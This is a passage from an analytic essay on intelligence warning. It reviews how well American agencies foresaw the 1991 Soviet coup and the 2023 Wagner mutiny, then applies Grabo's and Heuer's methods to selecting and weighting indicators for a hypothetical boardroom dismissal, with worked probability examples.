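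Berkowitz and Richelson, in *The CIA Vindicated* (1995), list the evidence the memorandum gave. Hardliners had talked in public about using the army to restore order. Officers who favoured democracy had lost important posts or retired. The army and security services had shown that they could move large numbers of troops into Moscow at short notice and set up a command structure to control them. Berkowitz and Richelson argue that anyone who expected no coup had to explain why the hardliners would take such risky or costly steps. Their argument treats acts that make little sense without intent as evidence of intent, but hardliners who expected Gorbachev to order martial law himself would have made the same preparations. The evidence therefore showed that they were preparing to use force, but not whether they would use it against him.

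A second CIA paper, *The Gorbachev Succession* (1991), followed almost the whole procedure. David Gompert and a colleague at the National Security Council requested it on 10 April, and the agency delivered it on 29 April. The declassified text names ten "traditionalist" leaders and assesses how each might behave. According to the paper, they hoped to preserve a centralised union, and some feared for their lives after the execution of Romania's dictator in 1989. Instead of staging a coup, they could keep Gorbachev as a respectable front for a gradual crackdown. But they would lose support by waiting, because the security services were splitting and the opposition was getting stronger.

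The analysts also wrote that the traditionalists were most likely to try to seize power if they feared that Gorbachev was about to share real power with the republics. Removing him legally would take a two-thirds vote of the national congress, on the grounds that he had violated the constitution. The analysts therefore expected an ultimatum to resign, with the vice president taking over, or a state of emergency under some kind of "National Salvation Committee".

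The following table compares their assessments with a list of plotters that reached the Americans in June and with the committee's actual membership.

| Person | CIA assessment, April | Named in June | On the committee in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kryuchkov, head of the KGB | Critical to any move | Yes | Yes |
| Yazov, defence minister | Willing accomplice, unlikely to take the lead | Yes | Yes |
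| Pavlov, prime minister | Unlikely to be a key actor | Yes | Yes |
| Pugo, interior minister | Willing accomplice | No | Yes |
| Yanayev, vice president | Probably a willing accomplice | No | Yes |
| Lukyanov, chairman of parliament | Traditionalists' most likely choice as successor | Yes | No |
| Baklanov, defence industry chief | Not among the ten | No | Yes |

Five of the committee's eight members were on the CIA's list, which is a good result, although anyone listing the heads of the Soviet security ministries would have found most of them. The ranking is more impressive. Just after the coup, intelligence analysts told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that if the coup had a single mastermind, it was Kryuchkov. This is only weak confirmation, since some of those analysts may have worked on the April papers, but the American ambassador, Jack Matlock, also came to regard Kryuchkov as the main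 organiser.

In May the CIA issued another assessment, "Gorbachev's Future". According to Berkowitz and Richelson, it forecast that the republics would take over much of Moscow's power in the next twelve months unless hardliners stopped them with a coup. This forecast identifies what each side stood to lose, but it is hard to score because it allows for both outcomes and gives neither a probability.

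### The June warning and the public signs

In the Carnegie Council's *Ambassador Jack Matlock on the 1991 Soviet Coup Attempt* (2011), Matlock describes a warning he received in June from Gavriil Popov, the mayor of Moscow. Popov visited him at his residence, where both men assumed the KGB was listening. While they chatted about politics, Popov wrote on a slip of paper that people were organising a coup against Gorbachev and that it could happen at any time, even the next day. He wanted Matlock to get word to Yeltsin, who was in Washington. Matlock wrote back asking who was behind it. Popov wrote down the names Kryuchkov, Yazov, Pavlov and Lukyanov, then tore up the papers and put the pieces in his pocket.

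Yeltsin advised the Americans to warn Gorbachev. Matlock warned him but left out the names, because he could not confirm them and thought the accusation would look like a provocation. Gorbachev laughed, then became serious, thanked Matlock and said he had the situation under control.

Gorbachev may have thought Matlock meant something else. *Moscow Prelude* (McMichael, 1991), a Radio Liberty analysis, describes how Pavlov had asked parliament on 17 June for emergency powers like the president's, and Yazov, Pugo and Kryuchkov had all spoken in his favour. Gorbachev got parliament to reject the request the day after he saw Matlock. In November the White House spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that it was unclear whether the June warning concerned the same plot that led to the coup. Popov was right about three of the committee's members, but he had said the coup could come the next day, and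 it came two months later.

The warning may also have changed what happened. President George Bush telephoned Gorbachev on a line that the KGB maintained and let slip that Popov was the source. Popov later guessed that Kryuchkov realised the plot had leaked and stopped preparing, which would explain why the August attempt was so badly organised. This is plausible, though nothing else in Matlock's account confirms it. An analyst who warns a leader about a plot should expect the plotters to hear of it and then prepare less visibly.

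There were also public signs, which McMichael collected:

- In May a hard-line newspaper, *Den'*, printed a discussion in which Baklanov, the navy's commander and another senior officer considered whether the army might have to run the country.
- In June and July armed men, in many cases interior ministry special police, repeatedly attacked border posts in the Baltic republics. Several attacks coincided with Gorbachev's diplomatic engagements and embarrassed him.
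- On 23 July twelve prominent people published "A Word to the People", an appeal to save the country that looked to the army for help. The signatories included Valentin Varennikov, who commanded the ground forces, and Boris Gromov, a deputy interior minister.
- In August the editor of *Den'* declared that it was time to seize power "by the throat", and Gorbachev's former adviser Alexander Yakovlev warned of a coup by the party and the state.

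McMichael published his list on 22 August, when he already knew which signs had mattered. Soviet newspapers had discussed a possible military coup on and off for more than a year, so talk of one was poor evidence that it was close. The July appeal was stronger evidence, because the two serving generals who signed it risked their careers and came from different ministries. Even after the coup had failed, McMichael could only guess whether either general had taken part.

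### The last weeks

Gorbachev planned to sign a treaty on 20 August that would transfer much of the central government's power to the republics. This was the trigger the CIA had described in April. McMichael thinks the plotters would have preferred to wait for winter, when shortages would have worn people down and cold weather would have kept them off the streets. But restoring central control would have been much harder once the republics had signed the treaty. Fischer adds a personal motive. Gorbachev had agreed with Yeltsin and the leader of Kazakhstan to replace the ministers in charge of the army, police and KGB, and Kryuchkov knew because the KGB had bugged the meeting. An outsider could have anticipated the signing but could not have known that the plotters' jobs were at risk.

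Even so, the American agencies thought other outcomes more likely than a coup. In July they issued a joint estimate with four scenarios for the next five years. According to Fischer, they gave no probabilities but agreed that the two most likely scenarios were a looser voluntary union and a violent break-up. A hard-line takeover was one of the other two.

The president's daily intelligence briefing for 17 August opened with signs of last-minute opposition to the treaty and included Yakovlev's warning from the day before. Berkowitz and Richelson report that Bush, on holiday in Maine, asked his deputy national security adviser, Robert Gates, whether to take it seriously. By Gates's account, he said yes, because the treaty date gave the hardliners their last chance and the conditions analysts had set as warning markers had been met. The coup began the following day, when the plotters detained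 Gorbachev.

### Why the Vilnius crackdown was easier to foresee

In January 1991 Soviet forces seized the television centre in Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania, which had declared independence. Fourteen people died. According to Berkowitz and Richelson, American intelligence had given good warning of the crackdown, partly because analysts had watched the army move troops and set up communications links.

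Analysts had much less to watch in August. The plotters did not tell many of the army and KGB units their mission, and much of the military leadership learned of the coup only after it had begun. American analysts were observing the same country only seven months apart, so a difference in their skill is unlikely to explain the contrast. The army had to assemble a force in Vilnius, a hostile city, whereas the ministers in Moscow already commanded the forces they needed and could decide late. Two cases cannot prove the argument about standing capability, but they fit it well.

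Analysts could infer little from the lack of preparation about whether the hardliners would act, but once the coup started, it helped them judge whether the plotters could keep power. The plotters had failed to capture Yeltsin and had made little effort to silence hostile radio and television stations. Yeltsin later told Matlock that the general ordered to attack him had telephoned to say he would protect him instead. In Singh's terms, the plotters had not persuaded other officers that they had won. American analysts quickly concluded that the coup would probably fail, and by the end of the first day Bush had moved from calling it "extraconstitutional" to denouncing it as illegitimate.

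### Whether the warning succeeded

Berkowitz and Richelson count the episode as a success. CIA analysts repeatedly called a coup a serious possibility, predicted that its leaders would act through a committee of national salvation, and judged that they could not hold power for long. Berkowitz and Richelson argue that no one could have predicted the morning of 19 August weeks or months ahead, because it depended on too many separate events.

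Others saw a failure. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, insisted that no one had warned him of an imminent coup. He recalled no earlier warning precise enough to act on, and said that any such warning must have got lost in the daily mass of information. McMichael subtitled his article "Warning Signs Ignored". Donald Jensen of Radio Liberty, in an exchange of letters published as Jensen and Matlock, wondered how so many people could have ignored a plan that official Moscow had discussed for months. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan charged more broadly that the CIA had misread the Soviet Union's condition as a whole, which is largely a separate question from whether it foresaw the coup. Matlock wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2011) that the plotters' identity should not have surprised Bush, because Matlock had sent Washington their names in June.

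The CIA also had critics at the time. On 30 April a member of the National Security Council staff complained that *The Gorbachev Succession* was out of date and made too airtight a case against Gorbachev's survival. He pointed to the accord Gorbachev had just reached with the leaders of nine republics. It was fair to ask for an account of how Gorbachev might survive, but the analysts had already discussed the accord and warned that a serious attempt to accommodate the republics would alarm the traditionalists. They were right, because the accord led to the treaty that set off the coup.

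Gates, by then director of the CIA, conceded in May 1992 that the agency "did not predict the precise timing" of the coup, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Gates Admits CIA Errors on USSR* (1992). He added that Gorbachev and Yeltsin had not predicted it either, and that the plotters themselves said they had decided at the last minute. In the agency's defence he cited a judgement from May 1991 that the situation was volatile and "could quickly unravel". *The Gorbachev Succession* uses the same words and adds in the same sentence that a succession crisis could come "with few indicators". It also says that outsiders would probably not detect the moves before a coup and, if they did, would not be sure what they meant.

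The plotters' claim to have decided late is self-serving but compatible with long preparation. An archived Wikipedia article, *1991 Soviet coup d'état attempt*, dates the KGB's first consideration of a coup to September 1990, and Jensen mentions an apparent approach to Yeltsin by Yanayev's aides in February 1991. The hardliners could have kept a plan ready for months without deciding to use it. An analyst who had learned of the plan in March would have been right that they were inclined to act, but might still have waited five months for the coup.

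People still dispute what the Soviet officials who declared emergency rule in August 1991 intended. According to a letter in The New York Review of Books, the military section of Russia's Supreme Court found, when it tried Varennikov in 1994, that there had been no conspiracy against Gorbachev and that he had not been a captive in Crimea. The diary of Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev supports the usual account, in which Gorbachev was under house arrest and refused to cooperate. If the court was right, the officials may have hoped to impose emergency rule with Gorbachev's acquiescence, and the phrase "with or without Gorbachev" was a better forecast than a prediction of his overthrow.

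The April papers are the strongest evidence in the CIA's favour, because they identified most of the main plotters, their motives and the event that would provoke them, almost four months ahead. The joint estimate of July counts most against it, since it did not put a takeover among the most likely outcomes only weeks before one began. The accounts of these papers give no probability of a coup by a stated date, so no one can score the papers as forecasts. They gave enough strategic warning for an embassy in Moscow to stock supplies and plan an evacuation, but not to decide which day to act.

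## Why timing is harder to foresee than intent

The CIA identified most of the plotters of August 1991 and the event that would provoke them, but not the day. Grabo would have expected this. In an article adapted from her handbook, she argues against the common belief that evidence improves as an attack approaches, so that anyone who can tell it is coming can also tell when. American agencies held a version of this belief in 1966, when they concluded that they would probably be unable to warn of a Soviet intention to attack until a few hours beforehand, if at all.

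### Why the last steps are the hardest to see

An army that means to invade has to move troops, fuel and ammunition for weeks or months, and can almost never hide all of this. Once everything is in place, it can attack more or less when it likes. Only small steps remain, as commanders confer, inspect their units, hand out ammunition and issue the final orders. Outsiders will probably miss these steps unless they have an agent at headquarters who can report quickly, or a well-informed defector arrives. Visible activity may therefore fall just before an attack, and an analyst who expects a final surge may find the lull reassuring.

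Outsiders also struggle to tell when preparations are complete. Grabo could not recall a case in which analysts had clearly established that a supply build-up was finished. This is hard to establish partly because supplies keep moving after fighting starts. Analysts tend to assume that an army is ready once the most conspicuous troop movements stop, so they often expect the attack too early.

Leaders can also change the date more easily than any other part of the plan. Once troops are in position, the order to attack need only be given a few hours ahead, and leaders can usually postpone even a large operation without much difficulty. Grabo cites a count by Barton Whaley, who studied deception in war, of 162 operations with a set date. About 44% started late, 5% started early and 51% started on schedule. Bad weather and administrative problems caused most of the delays. The German army postponed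 its Verdun offensive of February 1916 nine times because of the weather.

A spy who copied the date from the attacker's own orders would therefore have been wrong nearly half the time. The figure may be different for companies, because weather seldom delays a board vote and the date of a meeting is fairly firm once directors have received formal notice. Whaley also seems to have left out cancelled operations, since his three percentages add up to 100, and directors may well abandon a plan to remove a chief executive.

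Grabo ranks four judgements by how far anyone should trust them, starting with the most reliable. In the invented company they would be:

1. Are the directors preparing to remove the chief executive at all?
2. Have they finished preparing, with three votes, legal advice and a successor?
3. If they have not finished, when will they?
4. On what day will they act?

She thinks analysts have a good and sometimes excellent chance of answering the question about preparation correctly, but she calls the prediction of the day the least reliable of all. One reason is that a forecast of the day can be correct only if the judgement of intent is correct too. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that the directors mean to act, and a reliable source says they have chosen 10 June if they do. If boards keep to their dates as often as the armies in Whaley's count, which did so 51% of the time, the chance of a dismissal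 on 10 June is about 0.8 × 0.51, or 41%.

Her argument assumes a large early build-up, so it applies less well to a board that already has the votes. Buying a company is more like an invasion, because the buyer has to raise money and often wait for regulators, and much of that timetable is public.

### Manchuria and Czechoslovakia

From December 1944 to July 1945 the Japanese watched Soviet forces build up in the Far East. According to Grabo, they correctly judged that the Soviet Union would attack their army in Manchuria and that it would be ready at any time after 1 August. The attack came around midnight on 8 August, and the Japanese had no immediate warning. They had answered every question on Grabo's list except the last, which was when the attack would come. She gives no source for this account, and she infers that the Japanese troops were on high alert because they expected an attack.

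In the summer of 1968 the Soviet Union was deciding what to do about a reforming government in Czechoslovakia. Its forces and those of its allies had largely finished deploying by 1 August, and American intelligence agencies then gave their firmest judgement, that the troops were highly ready to invade if Moscow thought it necessary. But Moscow reached a shaky political agreement with Prague, and the agencies almost immediately began to emphasise the threat less, although more Soviet troops were moving into Poland and supply activity remained high. The invasion surprised them when it began on the night of 20 August.

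In her later book, Grabo is less sure that the troops were ready on 1 August. She says the military evidence would also fit a plan that had always been set for 20 August. Many people had expected Moscow to wait for the result of a Czechoslovak party congress in early September. So some observers expected the invasion too early and others too late, although both had reasonable grounds.

When an expected date passes without incident, the analyst should lower her estimate, but by how much depends on how confident she was about the date. Suppose she is 60% sure that a government intends to invade, and thinks that if it does, there is an even chance that it will do so by 1 August. If nothing has happened by then, the probability of intent falls to

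(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4),

or about 43%. If she had been 90% sure that a government with that intent would act by 1 August, the probability would fall to about 13%. Too much confidence about the date can therefore lead her to abandon a correct judgement about intent.

American analysts made a similar mistake over Korea in October 1950. They thought China's best time to intervene was before the North Korean army collapsed. As the collapse continued and China did nothing, they became more convinced that it had missed its chance. In the week before American forces first met Chinese troops, the warning committee judged it increasingly likely that China had decided against open intervention.

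### The Wagner mutiny of June 2023

Wagner was a private Russian army that fought in Ukraine. Its head, Yevgeny Prigozhin, publicly abused the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, for months before launching a mutiny on Friday 23 June 2023. His men took over a military headquarters in the southern city of Rostov-on-Don and drove towards Moscow, but he called them off on Saturday, about 120 miles short of the capital. The Russian government called it an attempted coup. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in the agency's *Fireside Chat with William Burns* (2023) that the main targets were Shoigu and Gerasimov, which would make it an attempt to force out the leaders of the armed forces rather than the president.

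Soon after Wagner's mutiny, US officials told reporters that they had foreseen it. *US gathered detailed intelligence on Wagner chief's rebellion plans* (Bertrand, Marquardt and colleagues, CNN, 2023) reports that American intelligence officials had an accurate picture of where and how Wagner planned to advance, but did not know exactly when Prigozhin would act. Officials said in a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal that they had learned in mid-June that he was planning armed action, but that its exact nature and timing became clear only shortly before it began. According to a New York Times report in the Deccan Herald, intelligence officials briefed the administration on Wednesday and a few congressional leaders on Thursday, the day before the mutiny.

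These accounts do not fully agree. The Times dated the first warnings that he might act to "recent days" rather than mid-June, and CNN's sources claimed to have known more about the plan than the Post's did. Nearly all the sources were unnamed officials who had reason to show they had not been surprised, and the three news organisations may have spoken to some of the same people. On the record, Burns only repeated President Biden's remark that "we knew things ahead of time". But CNN and the Post both reported that officials knew of the intent before they knew the timing, and officials who wanted to look well informed had little reason to invent that gap in their knowledge.

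Even Prigozhin's intent was uncertain. Just Security's *Early Edition* (2023), a digest of news reports, mentions that Wagner had been massing weapons and ammunition. One source said it had all happened so quickly that it was hard to tell how serious Prigozhin was about threatening the Russian military.

The probable trigger was a public order on 10 June, when the defence ministry told all volunteer units to sign contracts with it. The order, which Bertrand and colleagues say would take effect in July, would in effect have put Wagner under Shoigu's control. A senior Ukrainian official told the Post that his country's military watched Prigozhin after the announcement and increasingly believed he might turn his forces on Moscow, though they did not know when. Anyone who followed the news could have marked the three weeks between the order and 1 July as a dangerous period, and the mutiny began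 13 days into it. But this is easier to see afterwards, and a former intelligence official, writing in The Cipher Brief's *Prigozhin's Mutiny*, knew of no outside expert who had foreseen a full mutiny, even among those following the quarrel closely.

The date may also have changed. The Wall Street Journal reported that Prigozhin had planned to capture Shoigu and Gerasimov while they were visiting the region near the Ukrainian border. Picheta's summary of the report for CNN says that Russia's security service learned of the plot two days before it was due, and that Prigozhin had to change his plans at the last minute. A summary in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn says that the two men changed their travel, which forced him to act early. Two European security sources told CNN that no one had assessed whether he had a credible plan to capture them. If the Journal was right, anyone who predicted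 the date from the original plan would have been wrong.

### Why a date may be missing

An analyst may fail to learn the date for four reasons, and better collection of information helps with some more than others:

- The actor may not have chosen a date. Burns thought Prigozhin "was making some of this up as he went along". In such a case better information could show only how far the decision has gone. Grabo notes that leaders often decide in stages and may be committed to the goal while they are still trying different means.
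- The date may depend on a trigger. Better information can show what the trigger is, and some triggers have published dates. But if a general will act only when his rival falls ill, reading his letters will not reveal the day.
- The actor may have chosen a date and hidden it. In June 1967, on the weekend before it attacked Egypt, Israel sent several thousand soldiers on leave, and its defence minister said it would rely on diplomacy for the present. American analysts had already judged that Israel was ready to attack with little or no warning, but they did not know the exact time. Israeli leaders did know, so a better source could have supplied it.
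- The date may move because a warning has leaked. A very fast source might report the new date, but anyone who acts on that report may cause another leak. CNN's sources said American officials told few allies about Wagner because they feared exposing how they had learned of the plan.

Better collection can therefore fully overcome only concealment. It sometimes does, and the warning of Russia's invasion of Ukraine is an exception to Grabo's rule. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, describes how American and British intelligence services warned of the invasion three months ahead. Copple counts the appearance of field hospitals near the border on 19 February 2022, days before the first bombardment, as tactical warning. In Copple's view, the United States correctly predicted when the war would begin.

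Outsiders cannot lawfully eavesdrop on board meetings, so they will seldom discover a date that the directors are hiding. They can learn more about triggers, because companies, courts and lenders publish many of the dates on which a decision may depend.

### Dates that raise the risk

Several kinds of scheduled event can make a change of control more likely around the time they occur. A board meeting brings together the people who can dismiss the chief executive. A shareholder vote may change who sits on the board, and a court ruling may decide whether a disputed director can vote. Before a financing deadline, investors can demand a new leader in return for their money.

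The danger may come before a scheduled event, as it did with the Soviet treaty signing. Analysts should therefore ask who gains or loses power on each date, and mark the days before it as dangerous if someone would lose by waiting.

Suppose she puts the chance of a forced departure in the year from 1 May at 10%. The annual shareholder meeting is in May, and a large loan falls due in October. She judges that 30% of the year's hazard lies in the two weeks around each of these dates, and that the remaining 40% is spread evenly over the other 48 weeks. As before, a yearly chance of 10% corresponds to a total hazard of about 0.105. Each two-week window therefore has a hazard of 0.0316, which makes the chance of a forced departure in that window 1 − exp(−0.0316), or 3.1%.

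| Period | Risk spread evenly | Risk concentrated on two dates |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks around the May meeting | 0.4% | 3.1% |
| Two weeks around the October deadline | 0.4% | 3.1% |
| Any other two weeks | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| The other 48 weeks together | 9.3% | 4.1% |
| Whole year | 10% | 10% |

The yearly risk is the same in both columns, but in the concentrated version the risk in the May window is nearly 18 times that in an ordinary fortnight. Even so, there is about a 97% chance that nothing happens in that window. If the indications later raise the yearly risk to 40%, the risk is about 14% in each window and still less than 1% in an ordinary fortnight. The customer might then want a manager on call during the windows.

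If the May window passes without a departure, the chance of one in the rest of the year falls from 10% to about 7%, because the risk from that window is gone. It should fall a little further if the quiet meeting also makes her doubt that the directors want him out.

The 60% is invented, but she could replace it with a measured figure by counting how many past dismissals at similar companies came within a week of a scheduled meeting or deadline. If she cannot, she should try several values. With only 30% of the hazard in the two windows, each window would have a risk of 1.6%, still about four times the even rate.

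Analysts can also place too much confidence in known dates. In early 1972 American analysts expected a North Vietnamese offensive some time after mid-February, possibly to coincide with President Nixon's visit to China. The offensive began on 30 March. Grabo nevertheless considers the forecasts essentially right, and adds that telling anyone in February that they had another six weeks could have been dangerous.

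The analyst can avoid that kind of error by giving a window instead of a date. The window should open when the actor could first be ready and close when the opportunity ends, if there is a clear end. Grabo found that most attacks came later than analysts expected, sometimes much later, but a few came sooner. So the window should extend well beyond the most likely date without ruling out the days before it. In April the customer's analyst might have written that the board would probably act by the end of October, most likely around the May meeting or the October deadline, but could act on any day before then.

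### What an undated warning is good for

An official may object that a warning without a date is useless because he cannot stay on alert indefinitely. Scowcroft made a similar complaint after the Soviet coup. The objection is strongest when the response is expensive and hard to sustain, such as calling up an army's reserves.

But waiting for certainty is also risky. Copple describes how, before the war of October 1973, Israel assumed that visible Egyptian preparations would give it 48 hours' clear notice to mobilise. Egypt had accustomed Israeli analysts to yearly exercises near the border, and shortly before the attack it announced that it was releasing 20,000 reservists. Israel planned to call up its reserves at least two days before a war, but it began a partial call-up on the morning of 6 October, the day the war started. Copple recommends that military planners prepare on the basis of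 ambiguous warning. Copple also recalls a meeting at which American officers argued for more than 90 minutes about what an unambiguous warning would look like, without agreeing.

Whether a company's customer needs to know when the chief executive will be removed depends on what the precaution costs and how long it lasts. Suppose the removal would cost a customer with no second supplier $400,000, and finding a second supplier costs $50,000. If the chance of removal within six months is 40%, the expected saving is 0.4 × $400,000, or $160,000, more than three times the cost. The customer does not need a date, because the second supplier will be useful whenever the removal happens.

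Keeping a crisis team on call from May to October at $3,000 a day would cost about $550,000, more than the loss it is meant to prevent. Keeping it on call only for the four weeks around the two most likely dates would cost $84,000, but the customer would be without it if the board acted at any other time. A strategic warning is of little use to someone who can profit only by knowing the exact day, such as a trader holding an option that expires on Friday.

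## Choosing, testing and weighing indicators

The customer's case for a second supplier assumed a 40% chance that the board would remove the chief executive within six months. The base rate for a forced departure over that period is about 1.5%. The analyst can justify an increase that large only with what she has seen since January, so she has to show how she chose her indicators and how much weight each deserves.

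### Working backwards from the event

An analyst begins by writing down two or three ways a chief executive could be removed. Three directors might vote him out at a meeting he did not expect. The board might negotiate his exit and present it as a retirement. Or an investor might buy enough shares to elect new directors, who would then dismiss him. For each route, she asks what people would have to do first and which of those steps an outsider could observe.

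Grabo draws a list of indicators from three sources, which are logic and long precedent, knowledge of how the adversary's forces normally operate, and the adversary's behaviour in a recent crisis. A company's closest equivalent to military doctrine is its charter, bylaws and contracts, which set who can call a meeting, how much notice directors must get and how many votes a dismissal takes. Grabo considers past behaviour irreplaceable as a source, but analysts seldom get to observe it. She prefers a crisis that ended in war, because if a crisis fades away, no one can be sure which steps were preparations for an attack. By the same reasoning, an analyst learns less from a board that nearly dismissed a chief executive than from one that did.

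Each step then needs a source, a checking interval and a threshold. In the handbook extracts published as *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson advise analysts to fix the threshold in advance. People who have taken a position are slow to change their minds, and they tend to explain away gradual change until it is too obvious to ignore. For the invented company, the list might begin like this:

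| Route | What it requires | Where to look, and how often | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise vote | A meeting without the chief executive | Press and business contacts, weekly | Three or more directors hold an unscheduled meeting while he is away |
| Surprise vote | Independent legal advice | Legal press and court records, weekly | A report names a firm the company has not used before |
| Negotiated exit | Agreed terms of departure | Company filings, daily | His contract changes outside the annual pay review |
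| Negotiated exit | A successor who is ready | Results calls and staff announcements, monthly | A deputy takes his place at two events in a row |
| New directors | More votes | Shareholding disclosures, daily | A critical investor passes 10% |
| New directors | An election | Shareholder notices, weekly | Anyone nominates rival directors |

The checking interval should match how quickly the indicator can change. The training slides in Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012) include a chart that rates Zambia's stability every quarter from 1984 to mid-1986, on a five-level scale of concern. Its entries range from inflation to rumours of coup plotting. A quarterly check suits inflation, but a small group of officers could form a plot and carry it out between two ratings.

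Working backwards also assumes that somebody is preparing. The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid for analysts, classes coups as sudden hostile actions by a unified actor. It classes the popular overthrow of a ruler separately, as "system shock", because no single actor plans or controls it. Similarly, if a newspaper exposes a chief executive's expenses and he resigns two days later, the board had no plan to detect. The base rate for forced departures includes such cases, so even a perfect list of preparations would miss some forced departures.

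Grabo says that even a major crisis may involve only a small fraction of the actions on a comprehensive indicator list, and that the best collection system will observe fewer still. She would still keep the indicators that outsiders will probably miss, since someone may learn of one by luck.

American agencies once sorted their indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range, but mostly stopped because events did not keep to that order. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May. One regiment reportedly received its ammunition on 9 May, more than three months before the invasion, and then had to give it back. Issuing ammunition looks like a last-minute step, so it could have misled analysts about the timing. An agreement with an interim chief executive could mislead in the same way.

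### Testing the list

Heuer and Pherson give five tests of a good indicator, which translate easily to a boardroom:

- It is observable. Someone outside the boardroom has a reasonable chance of seeing it and reporting it accurately. A private call between two directors fails.
- It is valid. It bears on the change in question and does not fit at least some of the other explanations.
- It is reliable. Two people who check it would record the same thing. "The chair has cooled towards him" fails, but "the chair gave a long interview without mentioning him" passes.
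- It is stable. She can follow it over time, and it appears early enough for someone to respond.
- It is specific, or "unique" in their wording. It measures one thing and, together with the other indicators, points only to this change.

Almost any boardroom sign can also appear when no change of leadership or control is coming. Pherson Associates define an indicator as a set of observable facts that would be very unlikely to occur together without the event. Their signs of a drug laboratory include covered windows, extractor fans that run in cold weather and multi-gallon purchases of acetone. Many households cover their windows, but very few do all three.

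Heuer and Pherson also offer a procedure for checking specificity, the Indicators Validator. The analyst writes competing scenarios across the top of a table and the indicators down the side. In each cell she judges how likely the indicator would be to appear if that scenario were under way, on a scale from highly likely to highly unlikely. For the invented company, part of the table might read:

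| Indicator | Dismissal | New contract for him | Purchase of a rival | Planned retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company hires a new law firm | Likely | Likely | Highly likely | Could appear |
| Directors meet without him | Highly likely | Likely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Chair stops defending him | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Outsider agrees to serve as interim | Likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |

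She keeps the indicators with the most "unlikely" and "highly unlikely" ratings and drops those with few or none. The agreement with an interim ranks highest, and she drops the law firm. Heuer and Pherson suggest that if she struggles to find separate indicators for two scenarios, the scenarios may be too alike and she should merge them. She may well have to merge a dismissal and a negotiated exit, which look much the same from outside until the announcement.

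The procedure catches the common mistake of collecting signs that fit a dismissal without asking what else they fit. But it doesn't account for how common the other scenarios are, and she needs numbers to do that. Companies rarely buy rivals, so it may not matter much that a purchase would also bring in new lawyers.

### How far one indication should move the estimate

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an indication is if the change is coming than if it is not. Suppose 60% of boards hire a new law firm before they dismiss a chief executive. To find the comparison figure, the analyst imagines 100 similar periods that end without a dismissal:

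- In 10 of them the board is negotiating a new contract, and hires a new firm 60% of the time.
- In 5 the company is buying a rival, and hires one 80% of the time.
- In the other 85 nothing unusual is happening, and it hires one 6% of the time.

This gives 6 + 4 + 5.1, or about 15 new law firms in 100 periods. The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 15%, which is 4, so the indicator the validator told her to drop is worth having. If she already knew the company was buying a rival, however, the ratio would be close to 1, because the company would probably be hiring lawyers anyway.

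To use the ratio, she converts her starting probability P into odds, P / (1 − P), and multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A company with a 10% yearly risk of a forced departure has a risk of about 0.87% in one month, which is odds of about 0.0088. In this example, an unscheduled meeting has a likelihood ratio of 3, the chair's silence 2 and a law firm's involvement 4. If the three indications are independent, an analyst can multiply the ratios to get 24. Multiplying the original odds by 24 gives new odds of about 0.212, which is a probability of about 17%.

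All these ratios are illustrative. To measure one, she would have to count how often the sign appeared before past dismissals and how often in comparable periods without a dismissal. Suppose she found reports of a new law firm before 10 of 50 dismissals and in 25 of 500 comparison periods. The ratio would be 20% divided by 5%, or 4 again, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2 to 8.

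Some published research already implies a ratio. In Jenter and Lewellen's model, very poor share returns raise the odds of a forced exit to about 2.7 times the average. For most other boardroom signs, she would have to ask people who know boards well. She should ask for the two probabilities separately, because someone who gives only the first may not have thought about the second.

A sign's ratio also depends on the question. A board that will dismiss its chief executive in August may have hired lawyers by April, but if the question is whether a dismissal will happen in May, that board counts among those that are not dismissing anyone. The same sign therefore tends to have a lower ratio for a one-month question than for a six-month one, which is another reason why timing is harder to predict than intent.

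### When the indications share a cause

Multiplying the ratios to get 24 is valid only if each indication adds new information. Suppose the chair and the chief executive have quarrelled over whether to close a factory. The directors meet to discuss the factory, the company hires lawyers to advise on the closure, and the chair is too annoyed to praise the chief executive. All three indications come from one quarrel, and most quarrels end without a dismissal. If the combined ratio is 5, the probability for the month rises from 0.9% to about 4%, not 17%.

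To find a joint ratio, she estimates the ratio for each new indication assuming the earlier ones have already happened. The unscheduled board meeting has a ratio of 3. Among companies that have just held such a meeting, the chair's silence may be only 1.25 times as likely if a dismissal is coming as if one is not. Given both the meeting and the silence, the ratio for the law firm may be about 1.33. The joint ratio is 3 × 1.25 × 1.33, or about 5.

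For the analyst's own six-month question, with a starting probability of 1.5%, the chance of removal is about 27% if the indications are independent (a joint ratio of 24) and about 7% if they all come from one quarrel (a joint ratio of 5). At the prices assumed earlier, a second supplier is worth its cost only if that chance is above 12.5%, so the customer should pay for one only if the indications are independent. The analyst would need a joint ratio of about 44 to reach the 40% that the customer assumed. Her advice in April that the board was "probably" preparing a dismissal was therefore too strong, unless she knew more than those three facts or boards prepare dismissals far more often than they carry them out.

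A chronology can help an analyst see which indications belong together. Grabo rates it above every other method for organising indications, although it takes so much work that few analysts keep one. Entries are ordered by when events happened, not when they were reported, because reports can arrive weeks late. If a company hired new lawyers in February and a quarrel over a factory began in March, the quarrel cannot be the reason it hired them.

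Several reports of the same event are an extreme case of dependence. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) warns analysts about circular reporting, in which one piece of information arrives through several channels and seems to confirm itself. It tells them to ask whether information is first-, second- or third-hand, and to judge its quality separately from the reliability of the source. If three newspapers report that the board has hired lawyers, but two are repeating the first, the analyst has only one report.

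### When nothing appears

An analyst can also learn something from what she does not see. Heuer and Pherson tell analysts to include missing signs in their evidence and recall the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog did not bark because it knew the culprit. The weight of a missing sign depends on how often an outsider would have seen it. If p₁ is the chance of seeing the sign when a dismissal is coming and p₀ is the chance when it is not, the ratio for seeing nothing is

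(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀).

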